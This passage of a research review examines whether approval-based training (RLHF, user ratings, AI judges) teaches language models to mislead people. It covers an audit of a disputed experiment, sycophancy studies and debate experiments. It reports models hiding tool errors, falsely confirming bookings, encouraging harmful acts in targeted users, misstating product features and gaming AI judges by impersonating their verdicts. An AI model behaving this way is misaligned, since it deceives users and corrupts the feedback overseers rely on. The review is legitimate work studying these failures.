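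Two findings support that view. The policy received about two thirds of the problems in full, and the starting model solved only about 35% of them, so it had plenty of room to become more accurate. The control run, which rewarded programs only for passing all the tests, also produced a much smaller rise in false positives. If that run had the same token limits, as it probably did, the limits alone can't have produced the main result, though they could have combined with the weak tests to make it larger.

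### The re-run with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They also made the policy write its reasoning before its answer, whereas the original policy had answered first and then justified its answer.

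The instructions also changed. The new reward-model prompt included a direct question about whether the chosen answer was correct, and a note that a checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified. It specified a medium score for an incorrect argument for a correct answer, and a low score for a wrong answer.

With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the policy came to use both letters about equally. Chandna and colleagues also ran the new set-up with the text cut as before, to separate the effect of the missing text from that of the other changes.

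| Set-up | Text given to the models | Accuracy during training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code with Llama 2 | Start of the story for the policy, none for the reward model | Slipped, staying near 50% | Yes |
| New set-up with Llama 3.1 | Full story for both | Rose from 49% to 72% | No |
| New set-up with the cuts restored | Start of the story for the policy, none for the reward model | Stayed near chance | No |

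The first two rows differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause. The last two differ only in the text, and comparing them shows that the full story accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Part of the improvement may come from better formatting, because early in training the policy sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer. Accuracy on the training curves starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But a policy that always finished and guessed would reach only 50%, so formatting alone can't explain an accuracy of 72%.

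In the bottom row, cutting the text again did not bring back the reward hacking, which is a problem for both sides. Missing text alone was therefore not enough to cause it. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the reward hacking they saw was "entirely due" to the missing text, but their own test contradicts this. Something else in the new set-up must have mattered, perhaps the newer model or the new prompts. They also retuned the learning rate and the KL penalty, and a stronger penalty would suppress reward hacking on its own.

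They reply that the original result is fragile whichever change made the difference. If it disappears with a newer model or a slightly more realistic prompt, there is little reason to expect it elsewhere. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-supervised, describes this weakness as common in research on misaligned AI, where experimenters often report one configuration without testing how much the result depends on it. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored a fixed set of model outputs with different AI judges and cut-offs, the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

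The fragility argument depends on the definition of reward hacking. In this test, Chandna and colleagues counted it only if the reward rose and accuracy fell. The usual, broader definition also includes a rising reward with flat accuracy, and their description of the plots implies that the reward rose in every run. In the run with the cuts restored, the policy apparently earned more reward while remaining about as accurate as a coin flip, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that the policy's arguments had stopped becoming more persuasive, which only a test with human evaluators could have established.

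Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study in any of these conditions, so nobody knows whether the repaired model misled people more. They argue that a policy must learn to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. That is plausible, but a model can become more accurate and more misleading at once. Suppose the repaired model's false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original Chatbot Arena run. With accuracy up from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that evaluators accept would still have fallen from about 24% of all outputs to about 20%, even though each remaining error would have been harder to catch.

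The auditors also left the task-specific reward model alone and didn't train a corrected programming model. They see no reason the reward model would be free of the same faults. Each full-story run took eight high-end GPUs about three days, and the auditors had an academic budget.

### The original team's reply

The two teams discussed the findings but couldn't agree on what they meant, so Chandna and colleagues included the original team's reply in the LessWrong post. In that reply, the original team defends the experiment's purpose, the shortened inputs and the missing story.

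The reply says the experiment was meant to study flawed supervision. It calls the trained models "model organisms", meaning models that researchers give a known flaw in order to study its effects. The team deliberately chose flawed rewards but didn't prompt the policy to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. The reply argues that if using an exploitable reward were enough to make the resulting behavior intentional, the same would be true of all training on human preferences.

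A study of flawed feedback has to include flawed feedback, and nobody on the team was trying to produce fabricated quotations. But the reward model had to grade reading comprehension without the text, which made it much more flawed than a typical developer's. Readers would reasonably have expected the two to be about equally flawed, because the paper presented its training as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and criticized Denison and colleagues for using brittle rewards designed to be hacked.

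Flawed supervision doesn't explain the cuts to the policy's own input either. Researchers worry about RLHF largely because a model may come to know more than the people who judge it, and could then learn to hide what it knows. To study that, an experiment has to give the policy the story, even if the reward model doesn't get it. In the reading task, the policy had little more of the story than the reward model did, so it could learn to bluff but had little knowledge to hide. Bluffing also misleads people, but it is simpler to fix, by giving the model the information it needs or letting it say that it doesn't know.

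The team's better argument in its reply is that the reward models differed enough from the human evaluators to call the deception of people unintended. The reward models couldn't look anything up, while the evaluators could read the passage, and the trained model still misled the evaluators. In programming, the reward came from a fixed pair of tests, but the trained model's programs also passed tests that people made up during evaluation. The audit doesn't refute this argument, which concerns the part of the original finding that goes furthest beyond ordinary reward hacking.

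According to the reply, truncating long inputs is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including TRLX, the library the team used, and although leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, many others can't. This is a fair description of the software, and a small developer could easily make the same mistake. But developers who use such a library don't have to choose a setting that makes seven out of eight questions unanswerable, and one who knew about the problem would treat it as a bug, as Chandna and colleagues do. The point therefore supports only the claim that a badly configured RLHF run can produce a misleading model without anyone noticing, which is narrower than the paper's claim.

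The reply defends the missing story as a simulation of real supervision, since people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article. It cites earlier debate experiments in which judges also lacked the full text. The evaluators' results partly support this defense, since even before RLHF their accuracy was close to chance and they probably relied on the argument much as the reward model did.

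The design is an odd simulation of hurried people. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit. Those judges lacked the full story, but they could see which quotations were genuine, information the reward model didn't have. The Chatbot Arena voters had all the text they had asked about. A person with three minutes and the passage can also search for a suspicious quotation, and that risk gives a policy some incentive not to invent one. A more faithful simulation would have given the reward model the story and trained it on judgments that people made in three minutes.

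There is also disagreement about whether the paper disclosed the truncation and the missing story. Chandna and colleagues write that it never mentions either. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, without the passage, which fits the team's account that the omission was deliberate. But the table also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy part of it. A reader could easily have assumed that both models received the passage and that the table just didn't list it.

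The reply ends by calling intentionality a spectrum. The team stands by its claim of unintended deception but accepts that people can disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended. The label probably matters less than the practical question of how closely this training resembles how developers train their models.

### What survives of the 2024 result

The human measurements still hold, because no fault in the training code changes what the evaluators saw. The outputs were more misleading, and the experiment still shows that tricks learned from an automatic reward can work on people who had no part in the training.

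The audit greatly weakens the causal claim about RLHF. In the reading task, faults in the code removed most of the opportunity to become more accurate and nearly all of the penalty for making things up. The increases in the false positive rate were measured in models trained under those conditions, so they are poor estimates of what competently run RLHF would do. They might be too high by a little or a lot, and only a human study of the repaired model could show which.

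The programming result is more reliable than the other two. It is good evidence that rewarding a model for programs that pass too small a set of tests produces errors that people miss. But the programming run used no human preferences, and the two runs whose rewards came from human judgments have serious faults. The experiment's best remaining evidence therefore concerns a simulated evaluator, and how far ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people is still unsettled.

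Later work shows that a model can learn to exploit its judge even when no text is missing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Both models received the whole question. In the baseline runs, where the judge received no opposing arguments, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems eventually fell, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. This counts against the idea that truncation alone caused the reward hacking in the 2024 experiment. But the study did not test whether the wrong solutions would also have convinced human evaluators.

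There seems to be no published replication of the 2024 human study, with or without the repairs, and researchers still cite its finding without mentioning the audit. In their review of earlier work, Kenton and colleagues cite the study as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs. They don't mention there that anyone had questioned the training set-up, although the LessWrong post had been public for about eight months.

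## Other cases of training on approval, from user ratings to AI judges

Without a replication of the 2024 human study, evidence that its effect is general has to come from other experiments that train models on approval, whether from crowd-workers, chatbot users, simulated shoppers or a weaker AI model. These experiments give good evidence that approval can reward misleading answers and that models learn to give them. Evidence that real people then believe those answers is much scarcer. The best of it comes from a shopping task in which people could not check what a chatbot told them.

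### Raters who prefer agreement to correction

Some of the earliest evidence concerns sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants and found that all of them adjusted their answers to suit the user. For instance, when a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers examined people's comparisons of responses for a possible cause.

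They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model then predicted the human choice from those features. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, people were more likely to pick an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the strongest predictors. But they also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points.

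Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when truth and agreement conflict by having a simulated user state each of 266 misconceptions and ask for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated likeliest to be true, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the agreeing answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

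The comparison favored the false answers, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, and the corrections apparently weren't selected this way. The test therefore shows how people respond to unusually polished errors, which strong training might produce, but it is weak evidence of how often they prefer ordinary flattery to the truth. The workers also stated only which answer they preferred, so those who chose the false one may have believed it or may just have liked the writing.

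Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But they also tried best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With the same reward model, this method made the model less likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

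In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tracked this behavior across 13 saved versions of open models. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That training starts with imitating example answers, before any preference data is used, so the habit seems to begin before RLHF, even if RLHF can strengthen it.

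### How much bias it takes

Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased raters produce a reward model that favors agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. For each such pair, let P be the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer, so the log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)). If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones. When that difference is positive, light optimization increases sycophancy.

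Because the formula averages log-odds, its result can differ from a simple count of wins. In an invented example, a model has one way of agreeing with a user's error and ten equally likely ways of correcting it. Nine of the corrections are curt, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of them. The tenth is excellent, and only 1% prefer the agreeing answer to it. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its log-odds are +0.41 against each curt correction and −4.60 against the excellent one. These average to −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correcting the user.

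Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken view above correction. They added a mistaken view to each of a set of factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored the answers with the reward models. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so correcting answers scored higher more often than not. As the theory predicts, best-of-N sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. The overall effect of training therefore depends partly on which prompts it uses.

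In theory, a developer could keep sycophancy exactly as common as it was before training by subtracting a penalty of (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, e^(β·r), of agreeing and correcting answers. But the developer would have to know which beliefs are false, and lacks that knowledge in the cases where evaluators are easiest to mislead.

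None of this work tested whether sycophantic answers changed what anyone believed. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about the whole field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, arguing that researchers don't evaluate how people perceive sycophancy, even though it is a matter between people. Agreeing with a user's false belief and creating one both raise the false positive rate, but agreeing takes no persuasive skill.

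Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when raters wrote the prompt themselves, because people who share a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging answers to their own misconceptions, unlike the crowd-workers in the 2023 experiment, who judged answers to somebody else's.

### Ratings from users

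Developers like user ratings because they cost nothing to collect and reflect what customers want. Williams and colleagues tested the possible effects of training on such ratings, using other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated the conversations. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

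One of their four settings closely resembles the earlier example of an agent that hides installation errors. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over several rounds, it stopped mentioning the error and instead claimed that the booking had gone through, carried on as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

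Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

In the therapy setting, simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. In one version, only 2% of users behaved this way, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from background details in the prompt, and it encouraged them while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after training, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the behavior.

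Paid evaluators are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about who will grade its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share.

The simulated users rewarded harmful replies by design, so the high ratings for those replies are unsurprising. It is more informative that a safety-trained model discovered such replies within a few rounds, guided only by random variation in its own replies. But no real people took part. Another model wrote the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini did most of the scoring for misbehavior.

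For evidence about real people, Williams and colleagues cited the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. They argued that its results were probably a conservative estimate, since paid evaluators should be harder to mislead than users. The audit weakened that experiment's causal claim, so their argument has less support from human evidence than it seemed to have in 2024.

On April 25, 2025, a few months after that paper appeared, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Ratings from real users had contributed to the failure.

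OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. These testers were model designers with a trained sense of how the model should behave, so their unease doesn't show that subject experts would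 spot factual errors.

Unlike in the simulations, real users supplied the ratings in this case, and a product used by hundreds of millions of people changed as a result. The case is weak evidence about cause because the company released several changes at once, offered only an early assessment of them, and included no measurement of how much the ratings contributed in its account. The company also didn't measure what users came to believe. People in the trial may have found the flattery convincing, or they may have enjoyed a warmer tone without believing anything false.

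### Ratings before and after the outcome

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. To test how much the timing of feedback matters, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The shopper saw at most the prices and had to ask the chatbot about the rest.

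A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, if anything, and then picked which of two conversations it preferred. The researchers trained the chatbot on thousands of these preferences. In one condition, which they call RLHF although no person supplied the feedback, the shopper judged the conversations immediately. In the other, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first learned whether the product had the feature.

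They also scored how well the shopper did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $500 when the cheapest is $400 scores 0.8. In the simulations, immediate feedback raised shoppers' satisfaction but lowered their average score below 0, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight feedback raised both.

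The timing of feedback matters because a false claim by the chatbot can raise the shopper's expectations of the product, and immediate feedback depends on those expectations. Later feedback depends on how the product turns out, which is simulated. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false claim can't improve the outcome.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to each shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding and again after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices gave the regret rate.

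| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Shopping score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one was leading them to make bad purchases. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with how well people had shopped, so a developer collecting them would have learned very little about the quality of its advice.

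This is the most direct evidence outside the disputed experiment that a model trained on approval can mislead real people. Its main limitation is that participants didn't shop with the chatbot as it was before training. The human study therefore shows that one kind of feedback produced a more misleading chatbot than another, and only the simulations show that immediate feedback made the chatbot worse.

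The study was also narrow. It used ten shopping scenarios with replies prepared in advance, so the hundred or so people assigned to each chatbot reacted to a small set of texts. The difference in shopping scores has a p-value of about 4 in 100 million, but this was calculated across participants and doesn't show how the result would vary across other scenarios.

The participants could hardly have protected themselves by being more careful. They had no access to the product details and no second source, so even an expert on televisions who trusted the chatbot's description would have bought the same unsuitable set. The study shows how unreliable approval is when the person giving it can't check anything. Their situation was more extreme than that of an evaluator who has the text and three minutes to read it.

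### A chatbot that had the right answer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from largely the same team, examined what the chatbots claimed. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The team made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the chatbot's table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. In another, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it did not show whether the product had it. A language model then checked whether the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature.

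| What the chatbot's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row is relevant to the dispute over the 2024 experiment, where the policy in the reading task had little knowledge to conceal. After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot in that row contradicted the correct answer about two thirds of the time even though the answer was in its input, so missing information can't explain the contradictions.

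Liang and colleagues also tried to separate what the model "believed" from what it claimed. They asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and measured the probability it gave each option. After training, its claims followed these probabilities much less closely than before. The researchers conclude that training mainly stopped the model from reporting the truth, rather than confusing it about what was true. Probabilities on a multiple-choice question are a rough guide to what a model represents, but the direct comparison with the table supports the same conclusion.

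These rates come from a case where a misleading answer was especially likely to please the user. The researchers always asked about the cheapest product because a shopper would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. The effect was much smaller outside shopping. The researchers counted four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, but none of the four kinds rose by more than about 10% on two benchmarks covering other assistant roles and political topics.

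The paper reports two human studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, but these only checked the labels that an AI judge had assigned to the chatbots' language. The participants hardly agreed with one another about what counted as misleading. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. The AI judge matched the majority's view 70–90% of the time, but the majority's view is an unreliable standard when individuals disagree this much. The rates of false claims about a listed feature are more reliable, because each claim can be checked against the table.

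### A weaker model as the judge

The simulated shoppers were limited mostly by what they could see, whereas the judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment saw the whole problem but was less capable than the policy. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the policy's reward was the share of favorable verdicts.

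The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they have no relation to it. In the notation of the approval formula, it equals

(t − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (A(1 − A)))

In the earlier invented example, making wrong answers more convincing lowers this number from 0.35 to 0.11. In the baseline runs, the number fell steadily as the reward rose, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% before declining.

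Some of the tricks behind this would probably not work on people. The policy learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. A person would be suspicious of a solution that already contained a verdict. Other habits, such as authoritative language and skipped steps, could work on a human reader in a hurry. As the policy changed, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

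Reward hacking set in faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions, as raters do in standard RLHF. Kenton and colleagues also noticed that gains in reward from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than gains from checking true answers. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could use a trick learned on a few problems on many others.

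Their remedy was a form of debate in which the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was the share of verdicts that did not favor the solution. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up afterwards. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). Preventing accuracy from collapsing may be more useful than raising its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

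Part of the improvement may have come from slower training. To keep the two-player version stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch for solutions. The policy therefore had less opportunity to exploit the judge by any given step, which would delay reward hacking even without a critic.

The critic also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. The limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Instructions to be honest had little effect. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned no reward.

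Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions also became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It condemned correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In a longer version of the exchange, the critic first endorsed a solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. In the approval formula, this critic lowered t, the share of right answers accepted, whereas a misleading policy raises f.

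Wells and colleagues used smaller open models and easier problems than the Google team. Their policy could already solve most of the problems, and they restricted how long it could reason. But the results conflict less than they seem to, since the Google critic also exploited its judge until the researchers limited the length of its output. Both experiments suggest that an opposing adviser trained on a judge's approval has the same incentive to mislead as the model it criticizes, and that the rules of the exchange determine how well it succeeds. Because both used only AI judges, they don't show whether people would have believed the solutions or the objections.

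## The 2023 study of human advisers assigned to defend wrong answers

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University tested whether debate helps human judges find the truth when they can't check an answer themselves. For comparison, they introduced consultancy, a single-adviser protocol they describe as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both consultancy and RLHF, a person judges the claims of one adviser who knows more and may be misleading. The advisers in the main experiment were also human, so its results show how well capable people can mislead a careful judge. No model was trained on the judges' verdicts.

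### Judges who never saw the story

The questions came from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong and every reader with unlimited time had got right. They also dropped questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. All the stories were old science fiction, so general knowledge was no help. As in the 2024 experiment, judges chose between the correct answer and the best distractor. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was within five points of 50%.

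The advisers had the full story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In each round of a debate, each adviser could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant, working alone, could write twice as much, so the judge received the same amount in both formats. In one round, the judge could see at most about 1.8% of an average story.

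After each round, the judge could ask questions, then gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. In consultancy, the judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was right. A dishonest consultant couldn't refuse to answer, because the judge would have taken that as an admission.

Nineteen people served as both advisers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss tactics. These judges were unusually good at testing arguments, but they lacked expert knowledge of the stories because they hadn't read them.

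The scoring rule for judges was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

A judge who gives the right answer 90% loses 0.15 points, one who gives it 50% loses 1 point, and one who gives it 10% loses 3.3. Under this rule, a judge who is 70% sure gets the best average score by saying 70%. Wen and colleagues' programmers, by contrast, earned the most by always claiming certainty. The length penalty discourages judges from prolonging a session until they have seen most of the story. For a judge at 90%, another round is worth the penalty if it is likely to add about two percentage points of confidence. An adviser's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the adviser's answer, with no length penalty. The scores determined places on a leaderboard but not pay, which was hourly.

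### Ten points between debate and consultancy

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, including some in which GPT-4 played the advisers. The judges were always human.

| Advisers and protocol | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
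| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy had a p-value of 0.04. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. No other difference in accuracy between the four settings was statistically significant.

The conditions weren't perfectly controlled. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the team didn't develop consultancy until June or add GPT-4 until July. By then some participants had left, others had joined, and everyone had more practice. The researchers reused some questions, so the sessions weren't fully independent. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049, barely under the usual threshold. Two of the researchers together judged 36 of the human debates and got every one right, so some of the best results came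 from people who knew what the experiment was meant to test.

Two earlier experiments by an overlapping team (both Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, judges had 90 seconds with the passage. Quotations made them more accurate, but opposing arguments didn't. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, adding a round of rebuttals didn't help either. Under the weaker of two incentives to abstain, judges answered correctly about 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them.

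Michael and colleagues suggest that debate helped in their study because judges couldn't skim the story, could question the advisers, and could always ask for another round. If so, the benefit depends on the judge having limited access to the text, and the result may not apply to reviewers, who can usually open the document they are assessing.

The judges' average score in human consultancy looks worse than their accuracy. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, better than the actual average of −1.24. The length penalty lowered that average by at most about 0.2. If the judges had always given 74% to their preferred answer, with the same accuracy, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. Most of the remaining loss must come from judges who were too confident when they were wrong.

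### How the consultants misled judges

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If about half of the 96 consultancies were dishonest, as planned, that figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Judges counted as deceived if they ended up leaning even slightly toward the wrong answer.

One question shows how a consultant could make a convincing case for a wrong answer without inventing anything. A Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong option, that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, sounds natural in a Cold War story. In a human debate on this question, the honest side quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

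In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer and kept citing Pashkov's remark that his side would favor "any disturbance close to the United States". When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested but left out the planted invoice. The judge asked for the opening of the story, then the ending, then more about Pashkov's intentions. After eleven rounds the judge suspected the consultant of hiding evidence, but still assigned the wrong answer a 60% probability. Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts to illustrate the contrast, so they aren't a typical pair.

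The researchers then reviewed every human session in which the judge had been wrong and tagged the causes, allowing several per session. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest side failed to use an important argument or piece of evidence. These percentages are rough because the samples are small, about 13 of 25 consultancies and 11 of 24 debates.

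Judges were won over by rhetoric or style in only 8% of the errors in either protocol. The trained model in the 2024 experiment invented quotations, but the consultants couldn't, because the software verified each one. A dishonest consultant had to choose which genuine quotations to show, and verification doesn't protect a judge against omissions.

Persistent questioning sometimes led judges to the right answer. In one consultancy, the judge noticed that a quotation was cut short and asked for the words that followed. Those words mentioned a law that let convicts shorten their sentences, which supported the other answer, and the judge got the question right. Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as atypical. An RLHF evaluator who receives a finished answer usually can't ask such follow-up questions.

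"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" predicts that as advisers improve, consultancy will get worse, because a better liar hides evidence better, and debate will get better, because a better opponent is more likely to expose that evidence. The prediction about debate is less secure, since the dishonest debater would improve too. The paper acknowledges this, and also that its human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger adviser would find.

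### GPT-4 was a poor liar

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges did better when it was dishonest. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. In terms of the approval formula:

| Consultant | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% |

(The 88% is inferred from the overall accuracy, assuming that half the consultancies were honest.)

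GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human consultants did, and 26% of what it quoted was material it had already used, compared with 2% for people. Judges learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or argue for the other answer, because it sometimes revealed the truth. An unconvincing lie is strong evidence that the consultant is defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4 was honest, judges had no equally clear sign that they could trust it, and they rejected about a quarter of its right answers.

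There were fewer than 40 sessions of each kind, so the gap between 87% and 74% could be due to chance. The gap between people and GPT-4 at defending wrong answers, 40% against 13%, is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one 2023 model working from a prompt. Michael and colleagues note that they may not have found the best prompt, and that training meant to make GPT-4 helpful and honest may partly explain its weakness.

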